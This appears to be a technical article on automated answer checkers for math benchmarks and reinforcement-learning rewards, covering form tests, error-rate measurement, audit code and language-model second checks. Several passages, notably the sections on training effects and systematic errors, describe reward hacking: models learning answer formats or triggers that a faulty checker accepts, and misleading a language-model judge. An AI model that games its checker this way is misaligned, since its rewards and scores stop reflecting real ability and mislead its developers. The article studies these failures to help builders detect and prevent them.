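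Equivalence can be tested at seven levels of strictness. The strictest test requires two expressions to have the same tree, while a looser one allows any algebraic rearrangement. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* explains the need for so many levels with the example of a student who is asked to expand (x + 1)² and writes x² + x + x + 1. The answer is equivalent and expanded, but the student hasn't collected the like terms. Another student might collect them but write the terms in an unusual order, as in 2x + x² + 1. Most teachers would accept the second answer, and some would accept the first.

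STACK's EqualComAss test ignores the order of terms and factors but does no arithmetic, so x + y matches y + x, but x + x doesn't match 2x. STACK's *Rule-based answer tests* recommends it for checking that an answer is "simplified". If the expected answer were 5/7, the test would accept 5/7 but reject 10/14 and 3/7 + 2/7. It would also reject √76 if the expected answer were 2√19. STACK turns off automatic simplification for this test because otherwise the computer algebra system would simplify the student's answer before comparing it.

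Teachers can relax the test one rule at a time. In one of STACK's examples, the answer is the prime factorization 3 · 7² · 11. A rule that replaces a¹ with a makes 3¹ · 7² · 11¹ acceptable. Two more rules, which replace a⁰ with 1 and drop factors of 1, also allow 2⁰ · 3¹ · 5⁰ · 7² · 11¹. STACK applies the chosen rules until nothing changes and then compares the trees. Every rule is meant to shorten the expression, so the process always ends.

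Other tests look for a particular form, but some of them check nothing else. The test LowestTerms looks at whether the numbers in an answer are in lowest terms and the denominators are free of roots. STACK's *Algebraic Form* warns that it ignores the teacher's answer. SingleFrac checks that the answer is equivalent to the teacher's and is a single fraction, but doesn't require lowest terms. For 3/7 + 2/7, a teacher needs both:

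| Student's answer | SingleFrac | LowestTerms |
|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | Passes | Passes |
| 10/14 | Passes | Fails |
| 3/7 + 2/7 | Fails | Passes |
| 1/2 | Fails | Passes |

Decimals need care as well, because STACK's *LowestTerms* shows 0.5 passing that test and 2/4 failing it.

For questions that ask students to factor an expression, STACK has a test that requires an equivalent answer written as a product of powers of distinct factors that can't be split further. Whether a factor can be split depends on the numbers allowed. Over the rational numbers, x⁴ − 4 factors fully as (x² − 2)(x² + 2), but over the real numbers, x² − 2 splits again into (x − √2)(x + √2). STACK's test uses the rational numbers and ignores the order of the factors. Comparing the answer with the output of a `factor` function would be stricter than necessary.

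STACK's *Numerical answer tests* describes a test for answers rounded to two decimal places. It requires exactly two digits after the point, so a student must write 12.30 instead of 12.3. The test has to check the text the student typed, because the algebra system may add or remove zeros. Significant figures are harder to judge from the text because a number like 100 could have one, two or three. STACK therefore offers a strict test, which follows the formal convention, and a liberal one, which accepts 100 for any of the three.

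The *evaluation options* from Wiris, the maker of the quiz tool mentioned earlier, similarly let teachers set the tolerance, required form and treatment of units for each answer. Teachers can also stop decimals from matching fractions.

A training set may contain tens of thousands of questions, too many for someone to choose tests one question at a time, as a teacher does. However, most questions don't require a special form of answer, and those that do tend to contain one of a few standard phrases. A builder can search the questions for "simplest radical form", "factor", "lowest terms" and "decimal places", attach a form test to each match, and use plain equivalence for the rest. Someone should read a sample of the matches, since "factor" also occurs in questions such as "By what factor does the area grow?"

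### Fixing the format in the question

A builder can also avoid the problem by choosing or rewriting questions so that each answer has only one reasonable form. For example, DAPO, a reinforcement learning recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, uses training problems whose answers are all integers, so a checker can compare them almost instantly without algebra or a tolerance.

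Many problems don't have integer answers but can be rewritten so that they do. For x² − 2x − 18 = 0, the new question might be: "The roots are a ± √b, where a and b are integers. Find a + b." The roots are 1 ± √19, so the answer is 20.

The new question is easier to grade but differs from the old one in several ways:

- **It gives away part of the answer.** The model now knows that the roots have the form a ± √b.
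- **Some wrong answers pass.** A model that finds 2 ± √18 also answers 20.
- **The form still matters.** If the question had used (a + √b)/c and asked for a + b + c, then (1 + √19)/1 would give 21 and (2 + √76)/2 would give 80, although both are the same root. The question has to specify which one it means.
- **The rewrite can introduce errors.** Whoever changes the question must also calculate a new reference answer.

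Converting a problem to one with an integer answer loses more when the original answer is a formula. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², and a question that asks for the sum when n = 10 has the answer 100. But a model can get 100 by adding ten numbers, without finding the formula. Conversion also removes much of what a problem tests when it asks for a factorization, a domain or a general solution, and proofs have no final answer to convert. A model trained only on integer answers gets no direct practice in presenting these other kinds of answers, and its rewards don't measure whether it can.

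Multiple choice also fixes the format, but a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Extraction can make this worse. The Qwen grader takes the last separate letter from A to E in the model's answer, so "B or A" passes when the reference answer is A.

Even when every answer is an integer, someone must decide how strict to be about where the model puts it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* uses a Minerva-style check by default and has an optional, stricter check for boxed answers. As with reduced fractions, the stricter rule is easier to justify in training, where the model can learn it, than in a benchmark that is supposed to measure mathematics.

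## Measuring how often a checker is wrong

There are two ways to measure a checker's errors. One is to collect real answers from language models, have people or a stronger model label each one as correct or wrong, and compare the labels with the checker's verdicts. The other is to rewrite reference answers without changing their meaning, so that every rejection is a known error. Labeled answers show how many errors a checker makes in practice, while rewrites help find the causes. Published figures from both methods are easy to misread, often because they are percentages of different totals.

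### Labeling real answers

Huang and colleagues used the first method in a 2025 study, revised in 2026. They took 1,000 problems from each of four data sets (MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1) and collected 8,000 responses from two Qwen2.5 models and two DeepSeek models that reason at greater length. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labeled each response by comparing it with the reference answer.

To test the labels, they compared 1,000 of them with human judgments and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

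κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of matching labels and c is the share that would match by chance. If GPT-4o and the people each call 60% of answers correct, c is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a kappa of 0.93 means that they agree on about 97% of answers.

Label errors of this size have little effect on recall. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and the checker accepts 516 of them, a recall of 86%. If GPT-4o mistakes 12 of the 400 wrong answers for correct ones, and the checker rejects all 12, those 12 count as false negatives and measured recall falls to 516/612, or 84%.

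Huang and colleagues tested three checkers, from verl, Qwen and Hugging Face, on the answers of the larger DeepSeek model. All three had a precision above 99%. The paper reports an average recall of 86%, with 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest case, but its introduction gives 84% for Skywork-OR1. The two Skywork-OR1 figures probably belong to different checkers, since Gupta and Joshi cite this study for a range of 86% to 93% in average recall. If so, 86% is the figure for the checker with the lowest average recall. On general science questions, Math-Verify's recall was only 47%.

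Recall also fell as models got stronger. On average, Math-Verify accepted 92% of correct answers from the DeepSeek models and a higher share from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the checkers misjudging answers to hard problems that only strong models solve. This reduces a strong model's measured lead on a benchmark. For example, a model that solves 60% of the problems scores 58.8% if the checker's recall is 98%. A better model that solves 70% scores 64.4% if recall is 92%, so its lead shrinks from 10 points to 5.6.

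### A share of rejected answers is not an error rate

In their TinyV study, Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and that the PRIME checker rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. For CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, the share exceeded 50%.

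The paper's abstract wrongly describes this as over 38% of "model-generated responses". Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, so the 87,000 false negatives are about 9% of all responses and 38.5% of the rejected ones. Gupta and Joshi report the figure correctly, but the mistake may have spread, since Xin mentions reported false-negative rates near 38%.

A false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, or 1 minus recall. The share of rejected answers that are correct depends on recall too, but also on how good the model is. Here is a checker with a recall of 86% and no false positives, grading 1,000 answers from each of two models:

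| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 900 |
| Correct and accepted | 516 | 774 |
| Correct but rejected | 84 | 126 |
| Wrong and rejected | 400 | 100 |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 84/484 = 17% | 126/226 = 56% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. The share rises because the stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for the checker to reject.

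The count by Xu and colleagues puts an upper limit on the PRIME checker's recall. The checker accepted at most about 774,000 of the million responses. Even if all of those were correct, its recall would be 774,000/861,000, or about 90%. Its true recall is probably lower, because some accepted answers may have been wrong and because two models had to agree before an answer counted as a false negative. The 38.5% and 86% results are therefore compatible with similar recall, even though they sound very different.

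*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can learn from textbooks to solve olympiad problems, shows the opposite case. Its rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small Qwen model. A language model then marked 1,753 of the 5,981 rejected answers (29.3%) correct. That share is smaller than the one Xu and colleagues found, but the checker had accepted only 739 of the 2,492 answers counted as correct.

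Huang and colleagues don't report this share for Math-Verify, but one of their baselines gives a rough estimate. The baseline guessed at random whether each answer that Math-Verify had not accepted was correct. It was equally likely to accept correct and wrong answers, so its precision, which averaged 17%, is about the share of correct answers in the set.

| Source | Checker | Share of rejected answers that are correct | Recall |
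|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PRIME | 38.5% | At most about 90% |
| *StudyBench* | Its own rules | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Math-Verify | About 17% | About 92% |

Precision can mislead in the same way. With a precision of 99%, the checker in the earlier example would accept about 5 of the weaker model's 400 wrong answers, or 1.3%, and about 8 of the stronger model's 100, or 8%. A precision above 99% therefore doesn't prove that a checker rejects nearly all wrong answers, especially if the model is usually right.

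### Rewriting reference answers

Xin used the second method, metamorphic testing, in September 2026. This method pairs an answer with a rewrite of it, and the right verdict on each pair is known in advance, so no one has to label the pairs. Two of the rewrites are the full stop and the `\dfrac` from the section on parsing.

Xin applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some rewrites were wrong answers that a checker should reject, such as those that revealed the off-by-one threshold. Others, such as adding a unit, tested features that not every checker claims to have, and Xin reported these separately. The main results concern rewrites within each checker's declared scope:

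| Checker | Pairs in scope | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath text normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | About 42% |

The range from 53.8% to 95.2% comes from different inputs, as the second column shows, although Xin describes it as a comparison on identical inputs. The last column, calculated from Xin's rejection rates, compares all four on the same pairs. The normaliser no longer leads there, because it rejects every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, which Xin had counted as outside its scope.

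In Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation. The checker rejected 37.5% of the 634 rewrites of sets, a failure rate similar to that for spaces and punctuation but on far fewer test cases. Xin concludes that most of the errors come from cleaning the text, which is easy to fix, not from difficult LaTeX grammar.

### How the test design affected the results

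The totals depend heavily on one author's choice of how many rewrites of each kind to include. About half of the 31,266 pairs (15,704) differ only in spaces or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these and 2.8% of the rest. If such pairs made up a tenth of the test, the setting would accept about 94% of all pairs instead of 79.9%. Spaces and punctuation would still be the largest cause of its failures, but they would account for about 59% of them instead of 93%. Xin's narrow confidence intervals cover only chance variation, not the effect of changing the mix. Xin notes that real models don't produce the rewrites at equal rates.

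**Synthetic answers.** Xin wrote a program to generate 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the source data. The 37.5% for sets is therefore evidence of how Math-Verify handles sets, but weak evidence of how many errors it makes on the source data. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%. The top two checkers also swap places, with the SymPy cascade at 88.3% and the normaliser at 87.8%, although Xin writes that the order stays the same.

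All the SymPy cascade's failures were parsing errors, which is why its coverage was only 87.3%. It gave no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions. SymPy's LaTeX parser can easily read 2/4, so the installation was probably at fault, and the parser may not have run at all. SymPy's documentation warns that the version of ANTLR, the parser tool, must match the one that generated the LaTeX parser, and names version 4.10. Xin used 4.13.2. The package script *sympy 1.14.0 r2.ebuild* skips SymPy's LaTeX tests because they need an old ANTLR version.

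Xin's other figures support this explanation. They imply that the text normaliser rejected practically all of the 3,967 pairs on which the cascade gave no verdict, as we would expect if the cascade could compare text and numbers but crashed whenever it needed the LaTeX parser. If so, we can learn almost nothing from the 87.3% coverage about how well SymPy compares formulas.

**Missing dollar signs.** Math-Verify's LaTeX patterns miss a formula that has no box or dollar signs around it (see the section on parsing). Xin's examples have neither, and the paper doesn't explain whether the test program added either. It probably did for the LaTeX setting, because that setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions and could hardly have parsed them without a box or dollar signs.

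According to Hugging Face, Math-Verify recognizes a formula between single dollar signs only if it fits on one line. If the test program added a line break to an answer before enclosing it in dollar signs, Math-Verify would find no formula. In a real response, the line break usually comes after the closing dollar sign, which avoids the problem. Part of the 93.0% may therefore come from the order in which the program added the line break and the dollar signs. Readers can check this order in the code that Xin released before relying on the figure.

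Real users can run into the same problem, since the wrapping option in CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* is off by default.

The lowest result, 53.8%, comes from an unusual setting that reads only plain expressions, although many reference answers contain LaTeX. Hugging Face recommends reading model responses as both LaTeX and plain expressions, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* does so. The two Math-Verify settings disagree on 49.9% of pairs, or roughly 15,600. At least 7,100 of those disagreements are among the 8,313 pairs that Xin considers outside the plain setting's scope. On the remaining pairs, the settings disagree at most about 37% of the time, which is still a lot for two configurations of one library.

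The code that calls the library can change a verdict too. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares Math-Verify with the version built into verl. In one example, the reference answer is a list of ten integers, and the model puts five in one box and five in another. verl's version accepts the answer, while the library on its own rejects it. To show whether verl's version would also accept just one of the boxes, the test needs a matching wrong answer that leaves out the other box.

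### Searching for false positives

Most of Xin's rewrites can reveal only false negatives. To find false positives, a builder can use fuzzing: automatically generating many altered inputs and looking for ones the program handles wrongly. For an answer checker, the inputs are responses known to be wrong, such as those with a changed sign, a missing solution, two contradictory answers, or the right number in the middle of a sentence that concludes something else.

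In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) runs each response through a loose checker and a strict one. A person can then review the responses that only the loose checker accepts and decide which checker is right. In a small test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All 10 mentioned the reference answer without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the builder requires.

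A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60. However, its coverage was only 76%, compared with 90% for Math-Verify, so it may have avoided some errors only because it could not parse the responses.

Fuzzing finds faults but doesn't measure how common they are. If a checker accepts 10 of 60 invented wrong answers, its false-positive rate on real answers could be far lower than 17%, because models may rarely write such answers. The rate could also become much higher during training if the model learns to produce them.

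### A short audit procedure

The following steps combine the two methods. The first four take a few hours, and only the fifth needs people to label answers.

1. **Test the real setup.** Call the checker through the same code, with the same settings and library versions, as in the training run or benchmark. Start with a few pairs that need algebra, such as `\frac{2}{4}` and `\frac{1}{2}`. If these crash, the parser probably isn't working, and the later results would be meaningless.
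2. **Rewrite the reference answers.** Count the verdicts separately for each rewrite, so that one frequent failure doesn't hide the others. The code below does this.
3. **Test extraction.** Put answers into complete responses with the punctuation and line breaks that models normally write. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists useful cases, such as a boxed answer without the word "Answer" before it.
4. **Try wrong answers.** Include near misses, copies of the question and the wrong answers described under fuzzing. Read every case that the checker accepts.
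5. **Label real answers.** Take random samples of accepted and rejected answers from the model in question, and have people label them without seeing the checker's verdict. Count crashes and timeouts as a third group.

For the second step, `check` can be any function that takes a given answer and a reference answer and returns a verdict:

```
from collections import Counter

rewrites = {
    "larger fraction": lambda a: a.replace(r"\frac", r"\dfrac"),
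    "spaces":          lambda a: a.replace("+", " + "),
    "full stop":       lambda a: a + ".",
}

def rewrite_test(check, references):
    counts = Counter()
    for name, rewrite in rewrites.items():
        for reference in references:
            given = rewrite(reference)
            if given != reference:
                counts[name, check(given, reference)] += 1
    return counts
```

The function skips answers that a rewrite leaves unchanged. Otherwise, an answer of 5 would count as a success for the fraction rewrite even though it contains no fraction. If the checker requires dollar signs or a box, `check` should add them to both answers. The full stop should go after the closing marker.

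In the third step, the builder must decide how to handle responses with several boxed answers. In one *MATH-Beyond* case, the reference answer is 42 and the response boxes 42 and later 84. According to the benchmark's table, the checker should accept a response if any boxed answer is correct. This rule gives credit even when a wrong answer follows the correct one, and in training it would reward a model for boxing several guesses. Requiring the last answer to be correct is safer for training, except on problems with several solutions.

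The fifth step needs separate samples because errors are much more common among rejected answers. Suppose a checker has accepted 7,000 answers and rejected 3,000. People label 300 from each group and find 3 wrong answers among the accepted ones and 60 correct answers among the rejected ones. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives:

| | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (7,000) | 6,930 | 70 |
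| Rejected (3,000) | 600 | 2,400 |

Recall is 6,930/7,530, or 92%, and precision is 99%. The false-positive rate is 70/2,470, or 2.8%. The 60-out-of-300 share of correct answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so recall is probably between 90% and 94%. The false-positive rate is much less certain because it depends on just three answers. Labeling more of the accepted answers would make it more precise.

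It is better to label one response to each of 300 problems than eight responses to each of 38. A checker that misreads one response to a problem often misreads the others too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between such failures in groups of eight. At that level, eight responses to the same problem provide about as much information as

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

responses to different problems.

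During a training run, the builder should repeat the fifth step with answers from later stages. Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, while a model's answers keep changing during training. A checker with a recall of 92% at the start may do worse once the model solves harder problems, and the model may have found a wrong answer that the checker accepts. A sudden rise in reward is a good reason to label a new sample of accepted answers immediately.

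## Adding a second check by a language model

A common remedy for false negatives is to send the answers that the symbolic check rejects, and only those, to a language model. The model receives the reference answer, the given answer and usually the question, and decides whether the answers match. An answer counts as correct if either check accepts it:

```
def combined(question, given, reference):
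    if symbolic(given, reference) is True:
        return True, "symbolic"
    return ask_model(question, given, reference), "model"
```

Because the code tests for `is True`, crashes, timeouts and undecided comparisons also go to the language model. It returns the name of the check so that the builder can audit the two checks separately.

Running the symbolic check first saves time, and with a small language model it also improves accuracy. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted only 77% of correct answers to DeepScaleR problems when used alone, apparently because it overthought simple cases. Math-Verify accepted 93.5%, and the two together accepted 96.8%.

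### What a language model can repair

| Cause | Reference answer | Rejected answer | What the language model has to recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | π/4 | 45° | The question asks for an angle |
| Units | 3 | 180 minutes | The question asks for a number of hours |
| Wording | 1, 3 | 1 and 3 | "And" separates two values |
| Answer type | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | The question asks for a set |
| Notation | Cₙ⁴ | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | Cₙ⁴ is the number of ways to choose 4 things from n |

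The model needs to see the question to make several of these repairs. Huang and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for models without special training as checkers, so that they would overthink less. Without it, such a model can still convert 45° to π/4, but it can't settle the units example.

The prompt also has to specify how lenient the model should be. In one prompt from *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), the model must judge whether a competent mathematician would accept the answer, allowing a different order or notation but not missing or extra solutions. The prompt also states that an automated checker has already marked the answer incorrect. That statement may influence the verdict, so a builder should compare results with and without it.

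A language model that receives only the extracted answer can't repair an extraction error. If the checker extracts only the last of several boxed roots, the language model will correctly mark that answer incomplete. Giving the model the last few lines of the response would avoid this.

### Why the symbolic check's false positives remain

As in MARIO Eval, the language model never receives the answers that the rules accept. Suppose the symbolic check accepts a share R₁ of correct answers and F₁ of wrong ones, and the language model accepts R₂ and F₂ of the correct and wrong answers it receives. Together they have

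recall = R₁ + (1 − R₁) × R₂

false-positive rate = F₁ + (1 − F₁) × F₂.

For the DeepScaleR problems above, R₁ was 0.935 and R₂ was 0.50, which gives 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50 ≈ 0.968, the measured recall. The second formula never gives less than F₁, so adding a language model cannot lower the false-positive rate.

The builder still has to tighten the symbolic check to reject 10,001 for 10,000, "3 minutes" for "3 hours" or a copy of the question. Stricter rules also reject some correct answers, but the language model can accept some of these in the second check. For example, the symbolic check could accept only exact matches and leave rounded numbers and differing units to the language model.

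The language model's false positives matter even when F₂ is small, because most of the answers it receives are wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the symbolic check accepts 540 of them and none of the wrong ones. The language model then receives 60 correct answers and 400 wrong ones. If it accepts half of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones, it adds 30 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Early in training, when perhaps only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, the language model would add 5 correct answers and 18 wrong ones if both checks kept the same acceptance rates.

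### What changes in training

In symbols, the advantage that GRPO gives a response with reward r is

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the checker rejects all eight responses to a problem, every reward and the mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Suppose two of the eight responses are correct, and a second check accepts both after the symbolic check rejected them. The mean reward rises to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the second check accepts only one of the correct responses, that response gets +2.65 and the other gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

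Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the PRIME checker on 5,000 hard problems, chosen because weaker models rarely solved them, and had two large language models re-label the responses. Early in training, the PRIME checker marked every response wrong for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. So 15% of the problems looked unsolved only because of checker errors. The gap narrowed later in training.

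Large models are too slow and expensive to label every response during training, so Xu and colleagues trained a small one, TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters. It answers only "True" or "False", without writing out any reasoning, and added 6% to the training time. The table compares the accuracy of models trained with and without it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
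|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

The largest gain, ten points, is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the same team chose because their answers are hard to check. Without that set, the average gain is only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training problems also favoured TinyV, since all of them had produced false negatives before.

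However, the PRIME checker graded the other three benchmarks. A model trained with only that checker has learned to write answers in forms the checker accepts, so these results may understate the benefit of adding TinyV.

The study also trained Qwen2.5-7B only on problems whose answers are easy to check, as suggested earlier. This model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, lower than either model in the table. Part of the gap may arise because half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as the other training set.

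Huang and colleagues found that the second check raised average accuracy on six standard benchmarks by 2.3 points. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR problems. The model scored 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3 when the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also checked the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The second check lengthened training by 25.7%, or roughly 15 to 18 hours for a run of about three days on 32 GPUs.

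The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%. AIME answers are integers, which a rule-based checker is unlikely to misgrade, so the model had probably become better at solving problems, not just at passing the checker. But AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, and the team compared the best checkpoint of one run with the best checkpoint of another.

Using a different language model as the second check raised accuracy after training on Skywork-OR1 from 58.7 to 60.6. The gain was largest on general science questions, where accuracy rose from 41.4 to 45.0. Math-Verify has its lowest recall on these questions, missing about half of the correct answers.

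*Hybrid Reinforcement* instead uses a reward model to rank the responses that Math-Verify accepts and, separately, those it rejects. The reward model scores the quality of a response without needing the reference answer. In one possible setting, rejected responses get rewards from −0.1 to 0.1 and accepted ones from 0.9 to 1.1. A correct response that Math-Verify rejects can then outrank other rejected responses, but never an accepted one.

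This method produces a learning signal even when Math-Verify rejects every response. But if the responses are all wrong, training favors the wrong answers that the reward model scores higher, which may have sounder reasoning or just a more convincing style. On problems with hard-to-check answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.3 after training with both the rules and the reward model, 57.1 with the rules alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

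Against these gains, a model in training can learn to mislead a language-model checker, so that its rewards rise while its mathematics gets worse.

Another reason for caution is that 44 of the 46 model-training studies Gupta and Joshi count use a Qwen model. They also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH problems with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. If random rewards can add 21 points, a two-point difference between checkers needs confirmation on other models and newer problems.

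### Random noise or systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much checker errors matter in training. Cai and colleagues (2025), whose method Gupta and Joshi describe, treat the errors as random noise that occurs at a known rate and can be corrected with a formula.

Let N be the checker's false-negative rate and F its false-positive rate. If the errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − N and a wrong one earns F. Training depends on the gap between them,

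J = 1 − N − F.

With a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 1%, J (1 minus the false-negative and false-positive rates) is 1 − 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.85. The model being trained still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly than it would with an error-free checker. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to prefer wrong answers.

Some experiments support this view. Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH problems only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But the theory doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when researchers flipped 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

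Replacing each reward r with (r − F)/J corrects for the noise. In the example above, an accepted answer then gets 0.99/0.85 ≈ 1.165 and a rejected one gets −0.01/0.85 ≈ −0.012. Averaged over the checker's random errors, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as they would with a perfect checker. When J is small, dividing by it produces very large rewards, which makes training unstable. The correction also has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

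One version of the correction needs only N, which the builder can estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers, rather than all of them, to a small language model. With real checkers, this version raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone, about as much as the full second checks above did in different experiments. However, the correction can't identify which rejected answers were correct.

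Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, question the assumption that errors are random. A real checker tends to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain property, and a model can learn to produce or avoid that property. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer, and added one kind of error at a time:

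| Error added to a perfect checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX marker | Slower learning, similar final score |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower learning, but the model still improves |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts wrong answers only on one side of the right one | Worse than accepting both sides; accuracy can fall |
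| Accepts any answer containing a certain word | Improvement stops early or accuracy falls to almost zero, depending on the word |

The models could learn to avoid false negatives. For example, the Qwen model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected English. But models can't avoid false negatives if the checker rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, because then no change in format helps.

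False positives did more harm. The sum above equals 79.637, so a relative tolerance of 10% accepts any answer from about 71.7 to 87.6. With this kind of error, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rewards were then 1, so the advantages were 0 and learning stopped, as it does when a checker rejects everything.

The one-sided tolerance accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, but its results were worse, probably because it pushed the model to over- or underestimate. A checker's error rate before training, or its J, is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

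These errors were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic. The tolerances of 10% and 100% were at least 1,000 times looser than the Qwen grader's 10⁻⁴. The experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often ordinary math checkers cause it. The closest real example is a relative tolerance that accepts off-by-one answers for large integers, since it also rewards near misses.

The two views mostly concern different errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mainly slow training, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse the model's progress. They also report that nobody has tested the noise corrections against such false positives. Since rule-based math checkers mostly make systematic false negatives, a second check should help most with errors that a change of format wouldn't fix, such as those that occur when the parser can't read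 the reference answer.

A second check also has to add more recall than it adds false positives. In terms of the earlier formulas, J rises only if

(1 − R₁) × R₂ > (1 − F₁) × F₂.

If the rules accept 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the language model accepts 80% of the correct answers they reject, the left side is 0.08, so the language model must accept fewer than 8% of wrong answers. In practice the limit should be lower, because false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a code-writing experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

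Developers who can't use an accurate checker at every step may still be able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker at every tenth step, progress that would have stopped early was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

### Replacing the symbolic check

Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation*, propose replacing symbolic comparison in benchmarks with a language model that judges the answers. They argue that symbolic rules can't cover the variety of notations and answer formats, and show failures in two widely used frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, that their judge handles better. These cases are good evidence that a judge can fix known errors, but justifying dropping the rules would also require measuring how often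 the judge misgrades answers that the rules grade correctly.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examines 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. o3 matched the human label in 158 of them, or 94%. This is strong evidence for preferring o3 on such answers, but it doesn't give o3's error rate, because the sample leaves out cases in which both were wrong.

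They also trained models on 248,000 problems with answers of this kind, using the language model GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. It has about 80 times as many parameters as TinyV. Training raised average scores on their benchmark by 7 to 18 points, and this checker gave better results than Math-Verify or a smaller model trained to check answers.

A weak language model can be a worse judge than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. In another study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. However, xVerify, a language model trained to check answers,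 improved training results by only 0.8 points even though it was far more accurate than Math-Verify.

Replacing the rules with a language model is therefore easier to justify in benchmarks than in training, because the tested model can't adapt to the judge and a strong judge has to grade each answer only once. If a project uses language models for both purposes, the judges should differ. Aggarwal and colleagues computed rewards with GPT-OSS-120B but scored their benchmark with o3, which makes it less likely that a grading mistake the model learned to exploit in training also raises its benchmark score.
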